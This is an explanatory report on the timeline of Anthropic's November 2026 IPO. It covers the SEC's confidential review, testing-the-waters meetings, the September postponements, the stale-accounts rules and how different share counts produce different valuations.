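# The timeline and logistics of Anthropic's November 2026 IPO

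## The steps from a draft filing to the first trade

Anthropic set the price of its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. Buyers paid for the shares on November 20, when Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed.

The sale was an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before offering or selling shares in the United States, a company must register the transaction with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, or qualify for an exemption. This rule, which the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains for individual investors, determines the timeline. The company (the issuer) writes a long disclosure document, the SEC's staff review it, and only then can a group of banks (the underwriters) complete the sale. The exchange does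 most of its work at the end, when it opens trading.

### Choosing the banks and writing the draft

A company that wants to go public hires underwriters and lawyers. The underwriters market the shares, record investors' orders in a "book", and buy the shares from the company at a discount to resell them at the offering price. The lead book-running managers keep the book, advise on the price and largely manage the timetable, while co-managers mostly help to sell the shares. Anthropic hired 22 banks: Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as leads, fifteen more book-running managers in two tiers, and five co-managers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two outside law firms on its cover, Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati and Freshfields. The usual layout of such covers suggests that Wilson Sonsini represents the company and Freshfields represents the underwriters.

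Together these people write the registration statement, typically on the SEC's Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its finances and the terms of the sale. A company of Anthropic's size must include three years of audited accounts. This work has no external deadline and usually takes some months.

The company can then send the SEC a draft without publishing it. The SEC's staff have accepted these confidential submissions from companies of every size since 2017. The draft needs no signatures, auditor's consent or fee because it does not yet legally count as a filing, according to the SEC staff's answers to common questions, *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024). Since March 2025 the first draft may also leave out the underwriters' names, according to the law firm Goodwin's *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement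 Accommodations* (2025), so a company can start the review before it has settled on its banks. Confidentiality lets the company answer the SEC's questions, or drop the plan, before competitors have read its accounts.

The law gives a large company's draft filing less confidentiality protection than a small company's. The statute protects only certain drafts from "emerging growth companies", which generally have less than $1.235 billion in revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), so it had to rely on the SEC staff's policy. The staff suggest that companies in that position also consider requesting confidential treatment under a separate provision, Rule 83. Rule 135 lets a company announce in a limited notice that it has submitted a draft, but the staff warn that a public statement may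 affect whether the SEC can withhold the draft under the Freedom of Information Act. Anthropic announced its draft on June 1, 2026.

### The SEC's review

The draft goes to the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, whose offices each cover a group of industries. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the staff look for disclosure that seems to conflict with SEC rules or accounting standards, or that is materially unclear. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The staff send their questions to the company in a comment letter. The company answers each one in writing, revising the draft where needed, and the staff may then comment on the revisions. A company that thinks a comment is wrong can ask the head of the office to reconsider it.

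A law firm's note republished on Mondaq puts the staff's usual review period at 30 days. The note was written after a government shutdown had closed the division, and it said it was unclear whether the staff would keep to that schedule while they cleared the backlog. Later rounds tend to be shorter, but no rule limits their number, so this is the hardest part of an IPO to forecast. In the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), the staff offered to consider reasonable requests for faster handling and encouraged companies to discuss the timing of their deals with the examiners.

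The SEC publishes its staff's comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect, so the letters to Anthropic were not yet due to appear in early December 2026.

### The public filing and the roadshow

Once the company has resolved the SEC's main questions, it files the registration statement on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. This version must be complete, including signatures, audit reports and the fee. The earlier drafts become public at the same time, so readers can see what changed during the review. The company must then wait at least 15 days before starting the roadshow, the formal marketing period.

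Anthropic's public filing of October 26 left blank the number of shares, the price range and the delivery date. Its cover carried the standard legend for a preliminary prospectus, which says that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The cover also contained a delaying amendment. By default, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing, but this clause suspends that until the SEC declares the statement effective. A company can drop the clause and let the 20 days run, and the note on Mondaq covers companies that did so while the division was closed.

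In May 2026 the SEC proposed making the delay automatic and slightly changing the rules on how old a company's accounts may be, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk, wrote in *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework* that final rules could come at the end of the year and affect offerings in 2027. Anthropic's IPO went ahead under the existing rules.

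For the roadshow, the company prints a price range in an amended prospectus, and its executives present the business to investors. Fund managers tell the underwriters how many shares they would like and at what price. These "indications of interest" are not binding, because no sale can be completed before the registration statement takes effect. Together they form the order book. The company can raise the price or sell more shares if demand is strong, and can cut the price, shrink the sale or call it off if demand is weak. Underwriters usually place most of an IPO with institutions and wealthy clients; Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). *What's the Deal?* (freewritings.law, 2022), a lawyers' guide, puts pricing and closing within two weeks of the start of the roadshow.

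### Pricing, effectiveness, first trade and closing

Once investors have placed their orders, the underwriters recommend a price and the company decides. Both benefit from a higher price, because the company raises more money and the underwriters usually earn a percentage of it. But the underwriters also have to sell every share, and the clients who buy from them want a discount. A big jump on the first day pleases those clients but suggests that the company could have charged more. Anthropic priced above its range of $70 to $78.

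The registration statement usually becomes effective on the day of pricing. Once the company has resolved the SEC staff's last comment, it requests effectiveness, and the staff issue an order and post a notice on EDGAR. In its pricing notice, Anthropic (2026) gave November 18 as the date of both the pricing and the order. That day the company also filed a second registration statement under Rule 462(b), which lets an issuer add shares to an offering whose main statement is already effective. The second statement took effect on filing. After that, the issuer files the final prospectus, which includes the price.

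The first trade normally follows the next day. The company has to apply to the exchange for a listing in advance, as Anthropic had done by October 26. Nasdaq opens trading in a new stock with an auction that matches buy and sell orders at a single price. Investors who received an allocation pay the offering price, while everyone else pays the market price. The two can be far apart because the offering price is, according to the SEC's bulletin, a negotiated estimate of the company's value.

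At closing, the underwriters pay the company and receive the shares. Anthropic's closing came two days after pricing. A deal can in principle still fail before then, and the pricing notice made the closing "subject to the satisfaction of customary closing conditions".

### The over-allotment option and the lock-up

An over-allotment option lets the underwriters buy extra shares from the company, up to 15% of the offering, at the offering price less their discount. The underwriters sell these shares to investors at the outset, before they own them. If the stock then falls, they buy the missing shares in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company instead and avoid a loss. Anthropic's option ran for 30 days and covered 147 million additional shares, 15% of the 980 million in the base offering.

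A lock-up is an agreement by existing holders, such as founders, employees and early investors, not to sell their shares for a set time after the IPO, typically 180 days according to the SEC's bulletin. Few shares circulate during the lock-up, so strong demand can drive the price up steeply, and heavy selling after it ends can push the price down. Anthropic chose several release dates instead of one, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus.

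### Two ways to count a company's value

*Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) reported on November 10, 2026, that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion. The next day, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gave a figure of $1.4 trillion for the same price range. The two reports used different share counts.

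A valuation based on shares outstanding is the share price multiplied by the number of existing shares. A fully diluted valuation also counts shares that the company may still have to issue. These include shares under employee stock options (rights to buy at a fixed price), restricted stock units (shares that employees receive later, usually after a required period of employment) and notes that convert into stock.

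According to MarketWatch's reading of the final prospectus, Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reported another 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. Adding both in full gives 16.2 billion shares, worth about $1.34 trillion. Oreskovic reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the same price, which implies about 18 billion shares. Convertible notes probably explain much of the remaining gap, since the prospectus includes them in its total of shares under lock-up.

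### Who controls the date

| Step | Who or what sets the timing | Anthropic's date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential draft | The company | June 1 |
| Comments and revised drafts | The SEC's staff, and the speed of the company's replies | After June 1 |
| Public filing | The company, once the review is far enough along | October 26 |
| Roadshow | The company and its underwriters, after the 15-day wait | November 10 |
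| Pricing | Investors' orders and the state of the market | November 18 |
| Effectiveness | The SEC, at the company's request | November 18 |
| First trade | The exchange, normally the day after pricing | November 19 |
| Closing | The agreement between the company and the underwriters | November 20 |

The company has the most freedom at the start, and it can stop at any point before it commits at pricing. Between those points, its progress depends on others. It can ask the SEC's staff to hurry but cannot make them finish, and a bad week in the stock market can reduce investors' orders even when everything else is ready. A long review can also cause further delay, because the accounts in the filing may become too old to use, and the company must then add newer ones before it can go on.

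Any date reported in the press before pricing is a plan that holds only if each earlier step ends on time, so such reports add that the date may change. The company can say little to make the date more certain, because securities law restricts what it may publish about an offering before the public filing. In its June 1 notice, Anthropic (2026) said the draft gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review" and that the offering depended on market conditions. The public filing in October was no more precise, using the customary wording that the sale would start "as soon as practicable" after effectiveness.

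## First reports and the confidential filing, December 2025 to August 2026

On December 2, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired Wilson Sonsini, the law firm later named on the cover of its registration statement, to begin work on an IPO. The offering could come as early as 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the decision told the Financial Times that Anthropic had chosen the firm in recent days, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public*. Anthropic had also spoken with large investment banks but was not close to choosing underwriters. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Races OpenAI as It Preps a Mega IPO* describes the talks as preliminary and informal.

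Hiring a law firm was weak evidence of when Anthropic would go public. Wilson Sonsini had already advised the company since 2022, including on Amazon's investments. Anthropic was also negotiating a private funding round at a valuation above $300 billion, so it could raise money without an IPO if it preferred to wait. Its spokesperson told the Financial Times, in the version carried by LexisNexis, that companies of its size commonly operate as if they were already public, and added, "We haven’t made any decisions about when or even whether to go public". That reply is consistent with the report, because an IPO takes so much preparation that a company has to start well before it decides, and preparing does not commit it to selling shares.

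### An October target

The expected date narrowed in late March 2026. On the evening of March 26 in New York (March 27 UTC), Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was considering an IPO as soon as October and had held early discussions with banks about leading roles. Some of these people expected Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley to be candidates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026).

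At about the same time, the technology news site The Information, also citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic's executives had discussed an IPO as soon as the fourth quarter. The fourth quarter begins in October, so the earliest date is the same in both reports.

The Information also reported that bankers competing for the work expected Anthropic to raise more than $60 billion, which could have made its IPO the second-largest, behind the one SpaceX was planning for the summer. Bankers have a reason to promise a large sum when they want to win a client, and The Information cautioned that neither company would settle its figure until just before its offering.

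"As soon as October" means that October is the earliest date a source thinks possible, so a company that lists in December has not missed a target. Other outlets tend to drop the qualifier when they retell a story, which is one way a possibility became "the October IPO".

### The announcement of June 1

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC that day. The week before, it had closed a $65 billion private funding round at a valuation of $965 billion.

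In its seven-sentence notice, Anthropic identified the form and the type of stock, and said the offering depended on the SEC's review and market conditions. It said it had not yet set the number of shares or the price. It did not name a bank or exchange, or give a revenue figure or date.

Securities law is the main reason the notice is so short. Before a company files a registration statement, it may not offer its shares to anyone, orally or in writing, and "offer" has a broad legal meaning. Submitting a confidential draft does not lift this ban, because the draft does not yet count as a filing. Under Rule 135, which Anthropic cited in the notice, a public notice is not an offer if it carries a disclaimer and otherwise states only facts from a short list. The list, in eCFR's *Notice of proposed registered offerings*, includes the company's name, the amount and basic terms of the securities,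 any part of the offering that existing holders will sell, the expected timing, and a brief statement of the offering's manner and purpose. The company may not name its underwriters or include results, forecasts or a description of the business.

Rule 135 does allow a company to give the expected timing, so Anthropic could have written that it hoped to list in the fall. It chose not to, probably because a published target would become embarrassing if the SEC's review ran long or the market fell. The rule also allows a second notice to correct inaccurate reports about the offering, but that notice can include only the information needed for the correction.

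Journalists suggested dates instead. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) said the debut could come "as soon as this fall". The next day, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic could list in mid-August, about eleven weeks after the submission, if it moved as fast as SpaceX had. IPOs are usually rare in August because many bankers and investors are on holiday, but Axios thought Anthropic was one of the few companies that could sell shares at any time.

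### The lead banks and the race with OpenAI

Bloomberg reported on June 2 that Anthropic had chosen Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead the IPO, that JPMorgan was also working on it, and that more banks could join. It repeated that the company was weighing a listing as soon as October. The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO* shortens this to "targeting an October listing" in its summary but keeps Bloomberg's qualifier in the text.

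Some reports in July and August described all three banks as leading the deal. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley held the two lead positions in the final line-up, as in the June version.

OpenAI was preparing its own IPO with the same three banks and Citigroup, and commentators disagreed about whether it mattered who went first. The Next Web argued that the first company to list would set the benchmark valuation for the industry and get first access to institutional investors' money. Axios advised readers not to make much of the order, because investors already knew both companies well and could probably compare OpenAI's published registration statement with Anthropic's by the time Anthropic set a price.

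*Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that by mid-July OpenAI had moved its IPO target from the fall of 2026 to 2027. Anthropic could now delay its own listing by some weeks and still go public before OpenAI.

### Confidential review for a company of Anthropic's size

Anthropic had far too much revenue to qualify as an "emerging growth company". The test uses revenue from the last completed fiscal year, which was 2025 for a draft submitted in June 2026. Anthropic's revenue that year was roughly $10 billion, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic revenue surges 14 fold in Q2* (2026), or about eight times the limit.

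It therefore relied on the SEC staff's 2017 policy, which the staff can limit or end. A company using the policy must confirm in a cover letter that it will observe the 15-day wait before its roadshow. The policy covers only the review procedure, so a large company does not get the law's other concessions, such as permission to include fewer years of audited accounts.

The SEC staff ask for a substantially complete draft, but they will review one that omits accounts the company reasonably believes it will not need at the public filing. A company that submits a draft on June 1 and plans to publish it in the fall could therefore leave out its first-quarter accounts, because half-year accounts will have replaced them by then. This lets the review begin before the half-year accounts are ready.

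On May 19, 13 days before Anthropic's submission, the SEC proposed to extend the lighter disclosure requirements for small companies to a broader set of companies and to create a five-year "on-ramp" after an IPO, as Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not rely on these changes in its draft because they were only proposed.

### Testing the waters in July

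On July 15, CNBC reported that Anthropic was working with Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan to arrange meetings between its executives and prospective investors. The report again named October as the earliest date for a debut and added that the timing could change. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic schedules investor meetings for potential $965 billion IPO* attributes the information to one person familiar with the plans. Anthropic's spokesperson did not comment.

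CNBC's David Faber described the meetings as "testing the waters", the usual term for sounding out investors before a company commits to an offering. Financial News' *Anthropic IPO Countdown Begins...Investor Meetings Start* (2026) called them a late-stage step. Newsquawk's *Anthropic is testing the waters with meeting about a potential IPO* treated them as a weak sign, because in comparable cases the listing had come months later or been delayed indefinitely. The first reading is the better one, because Newsquawk was comparing Anthropic with companies that had not yet appointed banks or filed anything, and Anthropic had done both by early June.

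These conversations need an exemption because an executive who describes the company to a fund manager to gauge interest in its shares is legally making an offer. Only emerging growth companies had a general exemption until the SEC's *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019) extended it to every company through Rule 163B, which took effect on December 3, 2019. As with confidential review, Anthropic was using a concession that Congress had designed for much smaller companies.

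Rule 163B allows a company and its banks to speak or write to certain investors, before or after a filing, to find out whether they might be interested. The company must reasonably believe that each investor is either a "qualified institutional buyer", which generally means an institution with at least $100 million invested in securities, or an institutional accredited investor, a category with a lower threshold. The rule excludes individual investors, regardless of wealth. The company does not have to file its presentation with the SEC or include a prescribed legend.

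The meetings still carry legal risk. Investors who later buy shares in the offering can sue over materially false or misleading statements, and the SEC's staff can ask to see what the company handed out. When the SEC proposed the rule, it said the information must not conflict with material information in the registration statement. Some commenters objected that a company could hardly guarantee that the information would match a document it had not yet filed. Executives therefore have good reason to speak in general terms.

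Anthropic's meetings appear to have followed that logic. CNBC reported on August 13, citing unnamed sources, that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, was leading them. According to WorldPing's *Anthropic CFO Krishna Rao is leading early IPO meetings with investors*, the meetings covered broad themes such as the Claude models and management. GDN Online reports that participants did not discuss specific financial figures or a valuation.

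In a testing-the-waters meeting, a company learns only whether investors are interested and what worries them. It tries to fill the order book later, in a roadshow held once the prospectus is public. Pillsbury's *SEC Adopts Rule 163B Permitting All Issuers to Test the Waters* calls testing-the-waters meetings confidential and "commitment-free". If investors show little interest, the company can change the size of the offering or drop it before publishing its accounts. The July meetings therefore showed that Anthropic was preparing seriously for a fall offering, but they did not set a date.

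### A larger sale and a filing date

In the second week of August, several of Anthropic's investors told the Financial Times that they expected an October IPO at a valuation of $2 trillion or more, according to *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings to justify its $2 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). That was more than double the company's valuation in the May funding round. Existing shareholders gain from talk of a high price, and Anthropic's executives were avoiding the subject in their meetings, so the figure is better evidence of the investors' hopes than of the company's plans.

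On August 20, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic expected to raise at least as much as SpaceX had in its IPO, the largest ever, according to people familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic hopes to surpass SpaceX’s record IPO raise when it finally floats* (2026) covered the report the same day. Bloomberg's sources also said that Anthropic was preparing to file publicly as soon as the end of August, but that the details, including the size of the IPO, could change. A representative of Anthropic could not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

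The SpaceX record to beat was either the $75 billion it initially raised in June or the $86.2 billion total after the underwriters used their over-allotment option (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it*, 2026). Even $75 billion was well above the $60 billion that bankers had mentioned in March. Before the public filing, Anthropic also planned to complete a revolving credit facility, a loan it could draw on and repay as needed, for more than its original target of about $10 billion.

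On August 27 The Information reported, citing people familiar with the process, that Anthropic planned to publish its prospectus after Labor Day (September 7), slightly later than previously expected, and might list in late September or early October. Reuters relayed the story in *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* and received no immediate reply from the company. The Information expected the sale to exceed SpaceX's larger total, and reported that Anthropic was considering whether to let existing shareholders sell in the IPO and whether to set lock-ups longer than the customary 180 days.

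Under the 15-day rule, if Anthropic had filed on September 8, the first business day after the holiday, it could have begun its roadshow on September 23 at the earliest. To list in September, it would have needed to finish the roadshow in about a week, which is short for a sale of this size, so early October was more realistic. The schedule also left little time for another round of SEC comments. On September 4, Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) put the start of marketing in mid-October at the earliest.

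## Two postponements in September 2026

On September 2, the plan was still to publish the prospectus right after Labor Day. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that day that the public filing could come as soon as the following week. By September 18, the press had reported two postponements of the IPO, first to the last days of October and then to November. The explanation for the first was fairly clear, but different people gave different reasons for the second, some of them weak.

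### September 4: a listing just before the elections

Echo Wang of Reuters reported on Friday, September 4, that marketing would start in mid-October at the earliest. People familiar with the matter now expected the prospectus in late September and a completed listing days before the US midterm elections on November 3, but warned that the timing could change again. Anthropic and its banks declined to comment.

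These dates were feasible but tight. If Anthropic had filed publicly on Monday, September 28, the roadshow could have started as early as October 13 under the 15-day rule. After two weeks of marketing, the shares would have begun trading around October 28, less than a week before the vote.

One of Wang's sources said Anthropic first wanted to finish its revolving credit facility, which had grown to $15 billion. The company would next meet financial analysts, including some at the banks providing the credit, and it would then file its prospectus publicly. Companies usually leave a few weeks between the analyst meetings and the public filing, but the source expected a shorter gap because the analysts already knew Anthropic well.

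Arranging the credit first helps with the prospectus, which has to describe where the company will get its cash. A signed facility is easier to describe than one still under negotiation. The Next Web's *Anthropic will reportedly list days before the US midterm elections* adds that a credit line reassures new shareholders that the company will not soon need to raise money again. Other companies had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to supply Anthropic with chips and data centers, but none of that debt was on Anthropic's balance sheet. A facility in Anthropic's own name would therefore give investors some information about its credit.

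The Next Web calls the facility "the gate" and attributes the delay to this sequence of steps, not to the market. That is probably right, but Wang described the facility only as part of the process, not as the cause of the delay. Wang also noted that companies often change their schedules because of market conditions, regulatory reviews or other preparations, so the SEC's review may have played a part. The SEC can publish its letters to Anthropic from about December 17, and their dates should show whether its staff still had questions in September.

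The elections do not explain the first postponement. The Next Web wrote that campaign news could disrupt a sale in the last week before the vote, but that listing before the results would avoid any shift in the outlook for regulation. Nobody involved had named the elections as a factor.

### September 18: from October to November

Two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had moved the launch from October to November. 观点新媒体's *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI* (2026), which retells the Journal's story, describes the move as already decided. Reuters was more cautious, reporting in *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, that two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic "could" push the IPO past the midterms.

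The Chinese article also mentions that Anthropic was close to finalizing the $15 billion credit facility. So the first step in the September 4 sequence was still unfinished two weeks later, which alone put the October date in doubt. Suppose Anthropic had signed the facility on Monday, September 21, met the analysts that week and published the prospectus two weeks later, on October 9. The 15-day wait would have ended on Saturday, October 24, so the roadshow could have started on Monday, October 26. An eight-day roadshow, as long as the one Anthropic eventually held, would have ended on election day.

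This is only an estimate, since Anthropic may have met some analysts before it signed. But it shows that the October plan left little room for a late credit agreement, and that a late one would be enough to explain a move into November.

### The reasons people gave

According to the Chinese article, "some advisers" thought a November launch would give Anthropic time to show investors its third-quarter results, after OpenAI had released a new model in September. The article does not identify them. If they worked on the IPO, they would have known the plan, but they would also have had a reason to present a delay as an advantage.

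The model was GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3. It sold well to businesses, Anthropic's main market. The Straits Times cites data from Ramp, a corporate expense platform, in which Astra accounted for about 13% of companies' AI spending and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8%. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models, weekly spending on OpenAI's models had just exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

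Some investors told Reuters that they were reassessing Anthropic's lead. Others did not see Astra as a serious threat, because Anthropic was well ahead and large companies are slow to change suppliers. At the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, compared with more than $40 billion for OpenAI.

The advisers' argument is plausible, since newer results would help settle such a disagreement. But Astra was on sale for only 28 of the 92 days in the third quarter, which ended on September 30. The quarter's accounts could therefore show whether Anthropic was still growing quickly over the summer, but little about how many customers it would lose to Astra.

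#### A new model

Three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before the IPO to counter OpenAI's momentum. One person said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of that decision. People familiar with the company's thinking also described a debate about how to balance spending on new models against profitability, as interest rates rose and investors wanted profits sooner.

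Reuters did not report that the IPO was waiting for the model, although both appear in the same story and the Chinese headline puts them side by side. A later IPO would have left more time to test and release a model, but none of the sources gave this as a reason for the delay.

#### The dispute over AI safety

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and said safety concerns made it a bad time to list. Some people on social media suggested that Anthropic might want to wait as well, because of new questions about regulation and product liability.

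Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, wrote on September 14 that multiple sources still expected Anthropic to go public in 2026 and that the IPO calendar had not changed. Anthropic still needed the money, and it could argue that a public company is more transparent and therefore safer. Primack thought a large fall in AI stock prices was more likely than the safety uproar to change the company's plans.

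The Journal reported the move to November only four days later. Primack's sources may still have been right, since a November listing is still in 2026 and Anthropic could have changed its mind in between. But neither account of September 18 gives safety as a reason for Anthropic's delay, so the idea that safety was a reason rests on outside speculation and an analogy with OpenAI. The analogy is weak because OpenAI had reportedly moved its target to 2027 by mid-July, two months before Altman cited safety.

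Reuters' two sources did not expect the midterms to have a major impact on the offering. They mentioned the elections to indicate the IPO's timing and did not give them as a reason for the delay.

### How old the accounts may be

The move to November also had a legal effect, because the SEC cannot declare a registration statement effective if its accounts are too old, or "stale". Under Rule 3-12 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's rules on financial statements (reproduced by FindLaw), a company must add newer accounts if its latest balance sheet is 135 days old or more when the statement is due to take effect. These interim accounts do not have to be audited.

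The limit is 130 days for "accelerated filers", a category for larger companies that have been reporting to the SEC for at least a year. Anthropic was large enough but had never filed such reports, so it had 135 days. Under the 135-day limit, the last usable day is day 134, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

Accounts must meet the limit at each filing of the registration statement and again when it takes effect, according to Deloitte's *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented*. A company may therefore have to replace accounts that were acceptable when it published its prospectus a few weeks earlier.

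For accounts dated June 30, 2026, day 134 was November 11, which was Veterans Day, a federal holiday. Under SEC Rule 417, a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day. A legal guide on Mondaq (2008) applies the rule to stale accounts in this way. Anthropic could therefore have used its June accounts through Thursday, November 12.

Accounts dated September 30 can be used for longer than the usual 134 days, which would end on February 11, 2027. A company going public for the first time can use its third-quarter accounts until 45 days after its financial year ends, which for Anthropic means February 14. Its audited accounts for 2025 expire on the same day, because a new registrant's audited accounts may be no more than one year and 45 days old. February 14 is a Sunday and the next day is Presidents' Day, so the practical limit is Tuesday, February 16.

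| Date of the latest accounts | Last day under Rule 3-12 | Last day after adjusting for weekends and holidays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 31, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 |
| June 30, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | November 12, 2026 |
| September 30, 2026 | February 14, 2027 | February 16, 2027 |

The one exception to the February date is that the company must include its audited 2026 accounts if they become available before the registration statement takes effect, according to SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC.

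Under the September 4 plan, the registration statement would have taken effect in late October, when the June accounts would have been about 120 days old, two weeks short of the age limit. The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, when those accounts were 141 days old. A mid-November IPO therefore required third-quarter accounts.

#### The proposed change to the rule

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting public companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The proposal would also abolish Rule 3-12 and move a revised test into another rule. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) reported on September 1 that the SEC had received more than 80,000 comments, mostly opposed, and had announced no timetable for a final rule. On November 24, after Anthropic had listed, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect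 Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

The new rule would have helped Anthropic only if the company had chosen to report every six months. Manatt's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* explains that the proposed test depends on which periodic report a public company would already have had to file, not on a count of days, and treats a company going public as if it had the same duty. Quarterly reports are due at most 45 days after the quarter ends, or by mid-November for the third quarter. On November 18, a company reporting quarterly would therefore still have needed September accounts, while one reporting every six months could have used June's.

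Even then, the underwriters might have insisted on newer figures. Before a sale, underwriters ask the company's auditors for a "comfort letter" about the accounts and any later changes. Cahill notes that auditors can give the usual assurance about later changes only up to a date less than 135 days after the end of the last period they audited or reviewed. This limit comes from auditing standards, so abolishing Rule 3-12 would not remove it.

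### Was the new quarter the motive?

Anthropic may have moved the IPO to show its third-quarter accounts, or it may have moved the date for other reasons and then had to include them. The advisers' remark fits both explanations, because an adviser could mention the new figures as a benefit of a delay that was already unavoidable.

Anthropic's choice of mid-November is some evidence that the timing was deliberate, but it does not reveal much about the motive. The company could have waited for the elections to pass and still used its June accounts, because the SEC could have declared the registration statement effective on any of six business days from November 4 through November 12. A company that wanted only to avoid the campaign could have aimed for one of those days. But that would have carried a considerable risk, since a delay of a few days would have forced it to add a new quarter's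 accounts in the middle of the sale. A cautious company would therefore have prepared the September accounts anyway.

The evidence against the advisers' argument is somewhat better. Anthropic did not need to wait until November to give investors some idea of the quarter, because companies that sell shares soon after a quarter ends often publish preliminary estimates. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* reports that Anthropic disclosed third-quarter revenue to investors in mid-October, early enough for a sale at the end of the month. The delay added a full set of accounts, including costs and cash flow. These are more useful than a revenue figure, especially to investors worried about profits, but they are a weaker reason to postpone than the argument suggests.

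The revenue figure is also weak evidence against this motive. The Information wrote that it implied slower growth than in the second quarter, and argued that Anthropic might have waited too long to go public. By September 18, 80 of the quarter's 92 days had passed, so Anthropic's managers must have had a good idea of the result. If they expected it to disappoint, they had a reason to go public sooner. But they may have thought growth was still high enough to calm investors worried about Astra.

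If Anthropic had gone public in late October without waiting for its third-quarter accounts, it would still have had to report those results by mid-December. A newly public company must file its first quarterly report within 45 days of its registration statement taking effect, or by the normal deadline if that is later. Investors who had bought shares on the basis of the June accounts could have sued if the company had known of a serious slowdown and left it out of the prospectus. Waiting therefore also reduced a legal risk, though no source gave this as a reason.

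The most likely explanation is that the preparations ran late and pushed the IPO toward the elections, and that the prospect of newer accounts made it easier to accept a date in mid-November. The unfinished credit facility supports the first part of this explanation, but the only evidence for the second is what the unnamed advisers said.

The move also gave Anthropic more room for further delays. Under the October plan, a delay of just over two weeks would have made the June accounts stale. With September accounts, the company could postpone a mid-November IPO by almost three months before it needed newer ones.

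## The October plan: a roadshow from November 9 and a debut before Thanksgiving

On October 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic could start the roadshow for its postponed IPO as soon as the week of November 9, and that its shares could begin trading before Thanksgiving, November 26. Bloomberg's sources, people familiar with the matter, still expected a listing by the end of the year at the latest. Discussions inside the company were continuing, and the schedule could change again.

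The sources therefore thought the roadshow could start on November 9 at the earliest, and a debut before Thanksgiving was a goal. Only the year-end date was meant as a limit, though it was still an expectation rather than a commitment.

### What the draft prospectus added

Three days earlier, Reuters had seen Anthropic's still-confidential prospectus. Most of the news in its article, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), was financial. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, less than half the roughly $10 billion GDN Online had given in the summer but almost four times the revenue limit for an emerging growth company.

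The article says only that the debut would probably slip past the November 3 midterm elections, and it credits this to Reuters' own earlier report. That timing came from sources in mid-September, and the prospectus did not confirm it.

A prospectus is not a reliable source for an IPO date. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, eight days before the roadshow began, still gives no IPO date on its cover.

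Reuters reported that Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, the week before to counter OpenAI's momentum. That settled one question left open in September, whether the company would release a new model before its IPO.

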